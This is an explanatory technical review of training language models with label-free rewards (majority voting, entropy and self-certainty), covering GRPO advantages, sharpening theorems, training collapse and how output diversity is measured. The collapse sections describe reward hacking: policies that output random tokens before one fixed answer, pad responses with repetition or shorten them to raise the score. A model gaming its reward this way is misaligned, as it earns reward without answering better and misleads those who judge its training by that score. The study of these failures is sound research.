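# Preserving output diversity when language models are trained on their own agreement and confidence

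## Training a model on its own agreement and confidence

Reinforcement learning scores a system's outputs and updates the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers apply it to language models after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. For mathematics and programming, scoring usually requires a correct answer or a set of tests. Since 2025, several research groups have instead rewarded a model for giving the same final answer as most of its other attempts at a question, or for assigning high probability to its own words. Accuracy often rises under this label-free training, sometimes as fast as it does with true answers, but in many runs it then collapses. Meanwhile, the outputs become increasingly similar. Researchers have tried to keep them varied by penalizing drift from the starting model, rewarding uncertainty, limiting the size of each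 update, and rewarding the model for solving a problem at least once in several attempts. It is unclear how much these methods help.

### One step of training

A language model receives a prompt $x$ and writes a response $y$ one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and samples one. The probability of the whole response, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of the sampled tokens, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A rollout is a response sampled from the policy during training.

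Each rollout gets a reward $r(y)$. In labelled training the reward is 1 if the final answer matches a reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. The update depends on how a rollout did compared with the policy's average on the same prompt, and this difference is the advantage:

$$A(y) = r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[r(y')]$$

A policy-gradient step then changes the parameters by

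$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_i A(y_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of $y_i$ fastest. The update moves the parameters in this direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. Because the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, raising the probability of some responses lowers the probability of others. The trainer then discards the old rollouts, samples new ones from the updated policy and repeats the process, often for hundreds of steps.

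Much of the work on label-free training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Earlier practice was to train a second model, about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO replaces that prediction with the average over a group of $G$ rollouts to the same prompt, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

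$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose six of eight rollouts earn a reward of 1 and the other two earn 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each of the six gets an advantage of +0.58 and each of the other two gets −1.73. If only one of the eight earned the reward, its advantage would be +2.65. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the update. The full GRPO objective also includes clipping and a KL penalty, which label-free recipes often keep. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability beyond a set ratio within one update. The KL penalty, with coefficient $\beta$, penalizes divergence from a frozen reference model.

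### Why leave out the answers

Labels are expensive because mathematics needs experts to write solutions, and code needs test suites and somewhere to run them, so labelled training stays within curated domains (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025, *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*). Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, argue that superhuman performance will require models to train on problems whose solutions humans may not know. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, expect reliable labels to become harder to get as models reach expert level in specialised fields. If a model's own outputs contained a usable training signal, it could be trained on questions without labelled answers.

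### Rewarding agreement

A consensus reward treats the most common final answer as if it were correct. Shafayat and colleagues call their version Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), and its loop is short:

1. Draw a small batch of prompts (16 in their experiments).
2. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy (32), and extract the final answer from each.
3. Take the most frequent answer as the pseudo-label. Rollouts without a readable answer have no vote, and a prompt with no readable answers at all drops out.
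4. Give a reward of 1 to every rollout whose answer equals the pseudo-label, and 0 to the rest.
5. Make one policy-gradient update with these rewards, then start again with the updated policy.

In symbols, with $a(y)$ for the final answer of a response and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise,

$$r(y_i) = \mathbf{1}\big[a(y_i) = \hat{a}\big], \qquad \hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[a(y_j) = a\big]$$

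People call this majority voting, although the winning answer only needs more votes than any other. SRT works with any policy-gradient algorithm. Shafayat and colleagues used RLOO, which is closely related to GRPO. RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others and, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which uses the same reward but trains the model directly on the test questions, without their answers. The model is then graded on those same questions. For each question, the policy generates 64 responses, a vote among them sets the pseudo-label, and GRPO trains on 32 of them. TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight mathematics model from Alibaba, from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, a hard contest for American high-school students.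 On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

In both methods the current policy produces the pseudo-label, so the target changes as the policy does. This can help, since a better policy produces better votes, but nothing outside the training loop keeps the target from drifting.

### Why agreement can track correctness

The case for voting starts from an old piece of probability, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies to language models. If each of $N$ responses to a question is independently correct with probability $p$, then for odd $N$

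$$P(\text{majority correct}) = \sum_{k=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

and for $p > 0.5$ this tends to 1 as $N$ grows. At $p = 0.6$ a vote of 5 is right 68% of the time and a vote of 25 is right 85% of the time. At $p = 0.4$ a majority of 25 is right only 15% of the time, so voting makes matters worse.

For questions with many possible answers the condition is looser. If the right answer has probability 0.3 and no wrong answer has more than 0.1, a large vote will still find the right one. A large vote returns whichever answer is most probable under the policy, so its result is only correct on questions where that answer is correct. A model that is right 60% of the time on average may well have a wrong answer as its most probable one on a third of the questions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement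 Learning*, split the vote's error into two parts. One is chance variation from having few rollouts, which more sampling reduces. The other comes from questions where the most probable answer is wrong, and they note that one generally cannot identify this error without outside supervision.

Training nevertheless seems to work even when many pseudo-labels are wrong. When Zuo and colleagues began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the pseudo-labels were right, but 92% of the individual rewards were. This happened because most rollouts gave scattered wrong answers, and a wrong answer that differs from a wrong pseudo-label correctly gets a reward of 0. The 92% is less reassuring than it looks, though, because it includes these zeros. If 5 of 32 rollouts agree on a wrong answer, 2 give the right answer, and the other 25 give scattered wrong answers, then 25 of the 32 rewards are correct, but all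 the positive rewards go to a wrong answer.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer a better explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. All prompts share one set of parameters, and at practical batch sizes a prompt's own rollouts cause less than 1% of the change in its output, with the rest coming from other prompts in the batch. So a wrong pseudo-label does harm only if it moves the parameters in the same direction as many other wrong pseudo-labels. To test this, they computed the updates that voting and true answers would produce on identical rollouts. Across five models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the two updates pointed the same way, within error, after correction for sampling noise. In the first training batch of one model, the vote was wrong on 76 prompts, but the voting-based update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them, to a first approximation. Flipping up to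 30% of the true rewards at random left the direction of the update intact, whereas flipping the same share by a common rule (favouring short incorrect responses over long correct ones) destroyed it.

This is good evidence for single updates on small models. Errors shared by many prompts, such as a widespread misconception, would not cancel at any batch size. The equivalence also doesn't extend to a whole training run, where the model that Wilson and colleagues trained on true answers still ended up doing better on held-out problems.

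### Rewarding confidence

An entropy reward uses only the probabilities that the policy already computes, so it doesn't require comparing final answers. Three of its forms are common. In these forms, $p_t$ is the distribution over the next token at position $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens, $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary and $U$ is the uniform distribution over $\mathcal{V}$.

$$r_{\text{token}}(y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t), \qquad H(p_t) = -\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

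$$r_{\text{trajectory}}(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t(y_t)$$

$$r_{\text{self-certainty}}(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{T\,|\mathcal{V}|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \log\big(|\mathcal{V}|\, p_t(v)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Token entropy depends on the whole next-token distribution, while the trajectory-level version depends only on the probability of the token drawn. Self-certainty measures how far the next-token distribution is from uniform.

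An example with a four-token vocabulary shows the difference. With probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the token entropy is 0.94 (in natural-log units) and the self-certainty is 0.43. The trajectory-level term is −0.36 if the model draws the likely token and −2.30 if it draws another. With probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy falls to 0.17 and self-certainty rises to 2.08. With probabilities 0.997, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.001, the entropy is 0.02, so lowering it further would gain almost nothing, while self-certainty is 3.80 and has no upper limit.

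Zhao and colleagues replaced $r_i$ in GRPO with self-certainty, used seven rollouts per problem, and called the method Intuitor. They expected this to work because language models tend to be less confident on problems they find hard. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the link for token entropy and found it strongest in the last few tokens of a response, around the final answer, and weak in the early ones. The idea of training a model on its own confidence predates language models. Grandvalet and Bengio showed in 2004 that minimising entropy on unlabelled data can improve a classifier, as *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) recounts. In 2021, a method called Tent minimised entropy at test time to adapt image classifiers to unfamiliar data.

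The reported gains are uneven. Zhao and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics. Self-certainty training raised its accuracy on the MATH500 test from 54.4% to 61.2%, while training with true answers or with voting raised it to 63.6%. On a programming test, self-certainty training raised the model's score from 9.3% to 15.3%, and training on true answers had no effect. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that using negative entropy as the only reward worked at least as well on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as methods that used 60,000 labelled examples.

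Some of the accuracy gain from the entropy reward comes from tidier formatting. Prabhudesai and colleagues ran a control that rewarded only putting the answer in the expected format. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on MATH500, accuracy rose from 83.4% to 87.3% with the format reward and to 88.2% with the entropy reward, so most of the gain came from format. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 11.0% to 15.6% with the format reward and to 27.0% with the entropy reward, so format accounted for less than a third of the gain.

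### Accuracy in one attempt and in several

All these results are for pass@1, the probability that one sampled response is correct, averaged over questions. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. For a question that the policy gets right with probability $p$ per attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and one again averages over questions. Take ten questions and two policies. One policy has a 0.3 chance on each question. The other is always right on three questions and always wrong on seven. Both have a pass@1 of 0.3. With eight attempts the policy with an even chance everywhere reaches a pass@8 of 0.94, and the policy with fixed answers stays at 0.3. If that policy also gives the same wrong answer every time, its rollouts on those seven questions agree perfectly, all advantages are zero, and a consensus reward yields no correction from them.

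*SeRL* (2025), which trains a model on questions it writes itself, describes labelled training as converting pass@k into pass@1. The hope is that voting will do something similar, so that one response after training is as accurate as a vote over many responses was before. Zuo and colleagues found a larger gain with TTRL. On a set of American high-school contest problems, single responses from a trained 1.5-billion-parameter model beat the original model's 16-way vote by more than 20 percentage points.

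### The early gains of SRT

TTRL tests a model on the same questions it trained on, so the SRT experiments are better evidence of what the model learns from the reward. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, once with voting and once with true answers, and tested it on separate contest problems. On two of the sets, voting essentially matched the best pass@1 reached with true answers. On the third and hardest, the 17,398-problem DAPO set, accuracy rose similarly under both methods at first. With voting, it peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly 75% of the level that training with true answers finally reached, and then declined while training with true answers kept improving. At its peak, voting had about doubled the starting model's accuracy for all three training sets, without using labels in any update. It remains open whether training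 can preserve that gain while keeping the model's outputs varied.

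## Why these rewards narrow the output

Consensus rewards favour the answer that the policy already gives most often, and entropy rewards favour the responses that it already writes with confidence. Each update makes those outputs more likely, so they earn the reward more easily at the next step. He et al. formalised this feedback loop for majority voting. According to their theorem, for a single prompt, the probability $p$ that a response from the policy ends in the majority answer tends to 1.

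### The sharpening theorem

The argument begins with the usual objective for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For a given prompt, the trainer looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

If the reward stays fixed, this problem has an exact solution. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero, while requiring the probabilities to sum to one, gives

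$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. He and colleagues apply the formula afresh at every update, with the policy just before the update as the reference. (A reference model that never changes would hold $p$ below 1.) Since a consensus reward is either 1 or 0, responses with the majority answer gain a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ before normalisation and all others keep their weight. Adding up the responses with the majority answer gives its new share:

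$$p^*_{k+1} = \frac{p_k\, e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p_k}$$

Each full step multiplies the odds $p/(1-p)$ by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$ the factor is 7.4, so a share of $p = 30\%$ rises to 76% after one step, 96% after two, and 99.4% after three.

A real update is a single small gradient step, which stops well short of this optimum. He and colleagues model it as covering a fraction $\eta_k$ of the distance from $p_k$ to $p^*_{k+1}$. If the fraction is a tenth, a share of 30% rises to only 34.6%. After some rearrangement, the probability left over for all other answers is

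$$1 - p_{k+1} = (1 - p_k)\left(1 - \eta_k\,\frac{(e^{1/\beta}-1)\,p_k}{1 + (e^{1/\beta}-1)\,p_k}\right)$$

The bracket always lies between 0 and 1, so the leftover probability keeps shrinking.

The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update raises its share. The second assumption, as stated, is too weak. A share that went from 40% to 45% to 47.5%, with each gain half the size of the last, would rise forever without passing 50%. The proof uses a stronger condition, that $\eta_k$ never falls below some positive minimum. Because $p$ never drops below its starting value, the bracket then stays below a constant smaller than 1, and the leftover probability shrinks at least geometrically. (One inequality in the published proof is reversed, but this argument gives the same result.) The convergence rate He and colleagues give, $e^{-1/\beta}$ per update, holds only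 when $p$ is already near 1 and every update reaches the full optimum.

In the limit, every response with a minority answer has probability zero, and responses with the majority answer keep their relative probabilities from the starting model. So the theorem predicts that the final answers will all be the same, though the reasoning that leads to the majority answer can still vary.

To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained on four problems from the MATH benchmark, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answer started with 7% to 15% of the probability. Its share rose at each of the first ten steps, was about 80% to 91% by step 20, and reached 98.5% to 99.8% by step 50. The majority answer did not change on any of the four problems.

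This supports the mechanism well, but their ordinary runs use 8 rollouts per prompt, which makes a stable majority doubtful. An answer with a 12.7% share gets two or more of eight votes only 27% of the time, so early pseudo-labels depend heavily on luck. The policy may still converge, though perhaps on an answer that won an early vote by chance. Their default runs also have no KL penalty, so $\beta$ does not apply and only the small learning rate limits each step.

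Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) reach the same end point in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. Their Proposition 1 states that if training rewards the answer with the most votes, the probability of the policy's most probable answer converges to 1. If that answer is wrong, the result is reward hacking, where the policy earns more reward without answering better. They give no rate of convergence, and they don't list a stable majority as an assumption, although the result needs one because a small vote often misses the most probable answer. Their objective also includes a KL penalty to the initial policy, and unless that penalty is negligible, the objective is highest when the answer's probability is below 1. The proposition is therefore best read as describing training with a negligible penalty. In both results, the update doesn't depend on whether the majority answer is correct.

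For entropy rewards, He and colleagues offer a proof sketch. The trajectory-level reward is the clearest case. For responses of equal length $T$, the one-step optimum is

$$\pi^*_{k+1}(y) \propto \pi_k(y)^{\,1 + 1/(\beta T)}$$

Each update raises every probability to a power greater than 1 and renormalises. If the power is 2, three responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 move to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 after one update, and to 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02 after two.

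In their sketch, He and colleagues generalise this by claiming that a more probable response always earns a higher reward. That isn't true of token entropy, since two one-token responses drawn from the same distribution, one with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.1, earn the same reward. The pressure instead acts on longer responses, where an opening that leads to predictable text earns more than one that leads to uncertain text. He and colleagues exempt self-certainty from the claim, because a very unlikely response can also pass through sharply peaked distributions. They argue more loosely that self-certainty still favours peaked policies.

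### One dissenter in a group of eight

The arithmetic of GRPO shows how the narrowing works inside one group. Suppose seven of eight rollouts give the same answer and one dissents. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.875 \times 0.125} = 0.331$. Each agreeing rollout gets an advantage of $0.125/0.331 = +0.38$, and the dissenter gets $-0.875/0.331 = -2.65$. Other splits give:

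| Rollouts with the majority answer, of 8 | Advantage of each | Advantage of each other rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none left |

The penalty on each response that disagrees with the majority grows as agreement grows. Under GRPO, a single disagreeing response in a group of $G$ gets an advantage of $-\sqrt{G-1}$, which is −5.57 for a group of 32, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Under RLOO, which the SRT experiments used, its advantage is −1 whatever the size of the group.

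If the dissenter is the only rollout with the right answer, true labels would give it +2.65 and each of the others −0.38, which are the rewards from voting with the signs reversed. On questions that the policy nearly always gets wrong, voting lowers the probability of the rollout that labelled training would raise the most.

A unanimous group adds nothing to the update, so it neither sharpens the policy on that prompt nor corrects it. The policy's output on that prompt can still change, but only through updates from other prompts. If the right answer has a 1% share and a single wrong answer has the rest, 92% of groups of eight are unanimously wrong. In most of the others, the right answer appears once and gets a normalized advantage of −2.65.

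Entropy rewards have no such stopping point under GRPO. They take continuous values, so eight rollouts almost never receive identical rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies whatever differences remain. A group with rewards of −0.020 and −0.021 produces the same advantages as one with rewards of −0.20 and −0.30 in the same pattern. GRPO therefore keeps pushing the model toward confidence at full strength even when almost no uncertainty remains.

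### From narrow answers to collapse

On its own, the theorem predicts a milder decline than the one researchers observe. Suppose that on 60 of 100 questions the right answer is the most probable one, with a probability of 60%. On the other 40, a wrong answer is the most probable and the right one has a probability of 20%. Accuracy starts at 44%. Complete sharpening raises accuracy to 100% on the 60 questions and lowers it to zero on the 40, for an overall accuracy of 60%. If the policy sharpens faster on the 60, overall accuracy can climb to nearly 68% before it falls to 60%, which is still well above the starting point.

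SRT did much worse on the DAPO problems. Accuracy peaked at 400 to 600 steps, after which the consensus reward jumped suddenly. The policy's KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply when held-out accuracy began to fall. When Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the collapsed model wrote essentially random tokens followed by the same boxed final answer on almost every prompt. The model collapsed in a similar way when they trained on the easier MATH problems for more than two passes through the data.

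A policy that outputs random tokens and then the same answer to every prompt is optimal for a consensus reward, because its answers always agree. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem. The sharpening theorem doesn't predict this collapse, because it treats each prompt separately and its limit gives each prompt its own majority answer. A constant answer has to spread across prompts through the shared parameters. The random tokens are also inconsistent with the theorem's limit, in which the starting model's reasoning survives. The consensus reward depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't keep the reasoning coherent once the answer no longer depends on it. A collapsed policy can therefore have high token entropy and almost no answer entropy.

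This kind of breakdown can occur even when the pseudo-labels stay fixed during training. He and colleagues sampled eight rollouts for each of 1,024 prompts, took one vote per prompt, and made 1,024 updates against those votes. The consensus reward reached 1.0, and accuracy on three sets of contest problems fell to zero. Merely learning the majority answers would not explain why the policy lost the ability to solve other problems. The setting was deliberately extreme, since the policy kept training on old rollouts long after it had moved away from them.

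The size of the training set makes a large difference. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and tested it on the same problems, its rollouts for nearly every problem came to agree on a single answer, yet accuracy stayed high. They conjecture that with so few prompts, the rollouts soon agree on all of them and the gradient vanishes, as it does for any unanimous group. A large dataset keeps supplying prompts on which the rollouts disagree, and the model can easily remove that disagreement by giving the same answer to every prompt.

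He and colleagues tested this by training on subsets of the DAPO problems for 600 steps each. Training stayed stable on sets of 32 and 128 problems and collapsed on sets of 512 or more. They attribute the difference to how far the policy drifts from the starting model. The KL divergence was 0.057 after training on 32 problems and about twice that after training on 512. That seems a small difference to separate a stable model from a collapsed one, so the explanation is plausible but not settled.

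The form of the collapse also depends on the reward. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small Alibaba model, on the DAPO problems with five rewards and tuned the settings for each separately:

- Majority voting and self-certainty declined gradually and did not collapse within one pass through the data. He and colleagues suggest that voting holds up better because it acts on whole answers and leaves individual tokens alone.
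- Rewarding the raw probability of a response made responses shorter and shorter. This reward multiplies the token probabilities together, so length is costly. A response of 100 tokens at 0.99 each scores 0.37, while one of 10 tokens at 0.95 each scores 0.60.
- Token entropy and trajectory-level rewards led to repetition. Both average over the length of the response, so the policy can raise its score by padding. If 100 tokens of reasoning have an average entropy of 0.3, adding 300 tokens of a repeated phrase with entropy 0.01 brings the average down to 0.08.

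Nearly all the settings tested ended in decline, differing mainly in when it began. With the entropy rewards, the policy exploits the formula for confidence, almost regardless of how accurate its most probable answer is. Rewarding average log-probability instead of raw probability removes the advantage of short responses, but this is the same trajectory-level reward that led to repetition.

### Gains that sharpening does not explain

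If training only sharpened the policy on each prompt, the most probable answer to each training question would stay the same, and so would the accuracy of a large vote. But Wilson and colleagues point out that the accuracy of a 64-way vote rose from 66.4% to 85.2% when Zuo and colleagues used TTRL to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 questions without answers. Single responses from the trained model were also more accurate on average than the starting model's 64-way vote. The majority answer must have changed from wrong to right on at least 94 of the 500 questions, so the theorem's assumption of a stable majority failed. Some of the gain may come from tidier formatting, which can turn unreadable answers into votes, but formatting is also a skill that the model learns across prompts, and the single-prompt theorem does not cover that kind of learning.

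He and colleagues trained the same small model on 25 MATH problems, one at a time, with the trajectory-level reward, and tracked whether its greedy answer (the one it gives when it always picks the most likely token) was right. On 22 of the 25, a right answer stayed right or a wrong one stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident. However, when they trained the model on each of six problems where the highest-reward rollout was usually wrong, its answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. These two were favourable cases because the highest-reward rollout on each was usually right, so the model was already close to solving them.

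He and colleagues also trained with voting on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all the starting model's majority answers were wrong. From about step 100 on, all of the pseudo-labels were wrong, but accuracy on two separate contest sets still improved. This improvement cannot have come from learning the right answers to the training problems.

### When wrong votes cancel

One explanation is that wrong votes cancel across prompts, as Wilson and colleagues argue. They write the update from voting as a multiple of the update from true answers on the same rollouts, plus a remainder:

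$$G_{\text{vote}} = c\,G_{\text{true}} + E_{\perp}$$

The factor $c$ changes only the length of the step, while $E_\perp$, which is perpendicular to the true update, changes its direction. Each prompt with a wrong pseudo-label contributes an error, and the size of $E_\perp$ depends on how those errors add up. Errors in unrelated directions add like a random walk, so their sum grows with the square root of the number of prompts. The useful signal has a component that many prompts share, so it grows in proportion to the number of prompts and outweighs the errors in a large enough batch.

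Random mistakes show why the error rate alone doesn't matter. Suppose each true reward flips with probability $\varepsilon$. Its expected value becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon\,(1-r) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,r$$

Subtracting the group average removes the constant $\varepsilon$ and leaves the true update multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. This has the same direction as the true update whenever $\varepsilon$ is below one half.

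To test whether voting errors behave like random ones, Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every response, which let them compute the update under any reward from the same samples. Even updates based on true answers differ when they come from different prompts, so the researchers split the prompts into halves and compared the true updates from each. The cosine similarity between them was 0.37 to 0.84, depending on the model. The update from voting on one half matched the true update on the other half almost as well as the two true updates matched each other.

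On Qwen3-4B-Base, the true gradients of different prompts had an average pairwise cosine of 0.022 where the majority was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. The voting errors had average cosines of 0.0004 and 0.0002 in the same two cases, about the same as for a random reward.

Confidence rewards did less well on this test. A cosine of 1 with the true update, corrected for sampling noise, means that a reward moves the model in the right direction on average. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, majority voting scored 0.997 and Intuitor's self-certainty reward scored 0.902, or 0.969 after Wilson and colleagues removed the effect of response length. On two instruction-tuned Llama models, self-certainty's length-corrected score fell to between 0.76 and 0.79. Rewarding confidence favours the same kind of response on every prompt, so its errors share a direction and don't cancel. However, He and colleagues found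 that self-certainty declined as slowly as voting did, so the direction of early updates at best partly predicts how long a run will last.

Wilson and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same prompts, once with rewards based on voting and once with rewards based on true answers. Both runs used 256 prompts and 16 responses per step, with no KL penalty or entropy bonus. The starting model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps of training with voting, the majority answer was correct on 13 of these, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Since these problems were not in the training set, the improvement must have come from training on other prompts.

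Still, most of the gain looks like sharpening. Over all of MATH-500, training with the voting reward raised single-response accuracy by 23.7 percentage points but the accuracy of a 64-way vote by only 2.6, from 74.7% to 77.2%. Training with true answers raised single-response accuracy by 26.2 points and the accuracy of the 64-way vote to 84.5%. Labels did better than voting mainly by changing which answer the model gives most often. The voting run was also already drifting, as the gap between its consensus reward and its true accuracy widened from 0.09 to 0.15. In the run with true answers, that gap stayed between 0.09 and 0.10.

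The cancellation isn't perfect from one step to the next either. Over nine steps, the accumulated voting error grew slightly faster than a random walk would, though much more slowly than the accumulated signal. Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, for about 20 steps, and measured raw gradients, whereas standard optimisers rescale each parameter's update separately. They also note that token entropy in the voting run rose sharply after step 15, but did not analyse that stage.

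Twenty steps at their batch size amount to about 82,000 rollouts. SRT's accuracy peaked after roughly 205,000 to 307,000 rollouts, although the models and settings differ. So their measurements probably cover the period in which voting helps and stop before it fails. When a fixed answer wins the vote on every prompt, all prompts share the same error, and shared errors don't cancel.

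## What diversity means and what it is kept for

The collapsed SRT model produced extremely varied tokens but almost no variety in its answers. Researchers use "diversity" for at least four different properties of a policy, and a technique that preserves one may not help preserve the others. They usually want diversity in label-free training because it might let a model recover when the majority answer is wrong, but that argument depends heavily on which property they mean.

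### Four properties with one name

One of the four is token entropy, already familiar from the entropy rewards. Another is answer entropy, the uncertainty over final answers to one prompt. If a response ends in answer $a$ with probability $q(a)$, the answer entropy is

$$H(A) = -\sum_a q(a)\log q(a)$$

Path variety is how much the reasoning differs among responses that reach the same final answer. Pass@k measures coverage of correct solutions.

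An identity links token entropy, answer entropy and path variety. A response determines its own final answer, so the uncertainty over whole responses $Y$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)\Big] = H(Y) = H(A) + H(Y \mid A)$$

The left side is the total token entropy of a response, averaged over rollouts. $H(Y \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains about a response once its answer is known, which is one way to measure path variety.

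Suppose a response has 400 tokens with an average token entropy of 0.3 nats, for a total of 120 nats. If 32 different answers were equally likely, the answer entropy would be $\ln 32 \approx 3.5$ nats, less than 3% of that total. A policy could therefore go from complete disagreement to complete agreement on the final answer while its token entropy barely changed. The other 97%, $H(Y \mid A)$, isn't a clean measure of diversity in reasoning either, because it includes variation in wording as well as in method. Coverage doesn't appear in the identity, since entropy doesn't depend on whether an answer is right.

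### Cases that mislead each measure

Four simple policies show how far the measures can come apart on a single prompt:

| What the policy writes | Token entropy | Answer entropy | Path variety | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, then one fixed wrong answer | very high | 0 | very high | 0 |
| Many sound derivations of the right answer | moderate | 0 | high | 1 |
| A different wrong answer every time | moderate | high | one path per answer | 0 |
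| Random guesses among four options | any | high | any | near 1 for large k |

A model that writes random tokens before a fixed answer can score high on both token entropy and path variety without varied reasoning. Comparing the texts directly doesn't help, because two strings of random tokens share few phrases and so look like two very different arguments. Detecting the problem requires checking that the reasoning leads to the answer.

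Most mathematics problems have one right answer, so the ideal policy has zero answer entropy, and losing that entropy isn't a fault in itself. But answer entropy is misleading, because it is zero both for a policy that reaches the right answer by many derivations and for a collapsed policy. The variety of derivations may still be worth keeping.

Conversely, answer entropy is misleadingly high when rollouts give many different wrong answers. A group of 32 rollouts with 32 different wrong answers has the highest answer entropy possible for its size and no coverage.

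Pass@k is the only one of the four that depends on correctness, but guessing can inflate it. On a question with four options, a policy that guesses at random has a pass@16 of $1 - 0.75^{16} = 0.99$. He and colleagues, who raise this objection, tried using the gap between pass@256 and pass@1 to predict how much seven models would gain from labelled training. The gap was a less reliable predictor than the number of steps each model trained under voting before nearly all its rewards were wrong. Computing pass@k also requires the correct answers, so label-free training can't use it as a reward and has to rely on entropy, counts of answers or some similar proxy to protect coverage.

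High token entropy does not seem to offer much protection against collapse. He et al. used majority voting to train Qwen2.5-1.5B and a version of it that had already learned from a stronger model's written reasoning. The plain model started with higher token entropy, yet by step 200 almost none of its rewards matched the true ones. The other version's share of matching rewards stayed above 80% throughout. In the same test, a plain Llama model failed by step 40, while its instruction-tuned version lasted longer despite lower starting entropy. The models in each pair differ in far more than entropy, so these results show only that high starting entropy didn't prevent collapse, not that entropy is harmful.

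### Counting distinct answers

A simple way to track answer diversity during training is to count the distinct answers in each group of rollouts. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports this count for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained on 7,500 competition problems with eight rollouts per problem. Under majority voting, the rollouts soon converged on one dominant answer, while under the paper's own method the count stayed high throughout. The count is a cruder measure than answer entropy. Groups split seven to one and four to four both contain two answers, but their entropies are 0.38 and 0.69.

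JURY-RL uses the majority vote only to choose which answer to check with Lean, a programming language that can verify mathematical proofs. If the check succeeds, rollouts with that answer receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0. Otherwise, a fallback reward called ResZero sets the majority answer aside and compares the remaining answers with one another.

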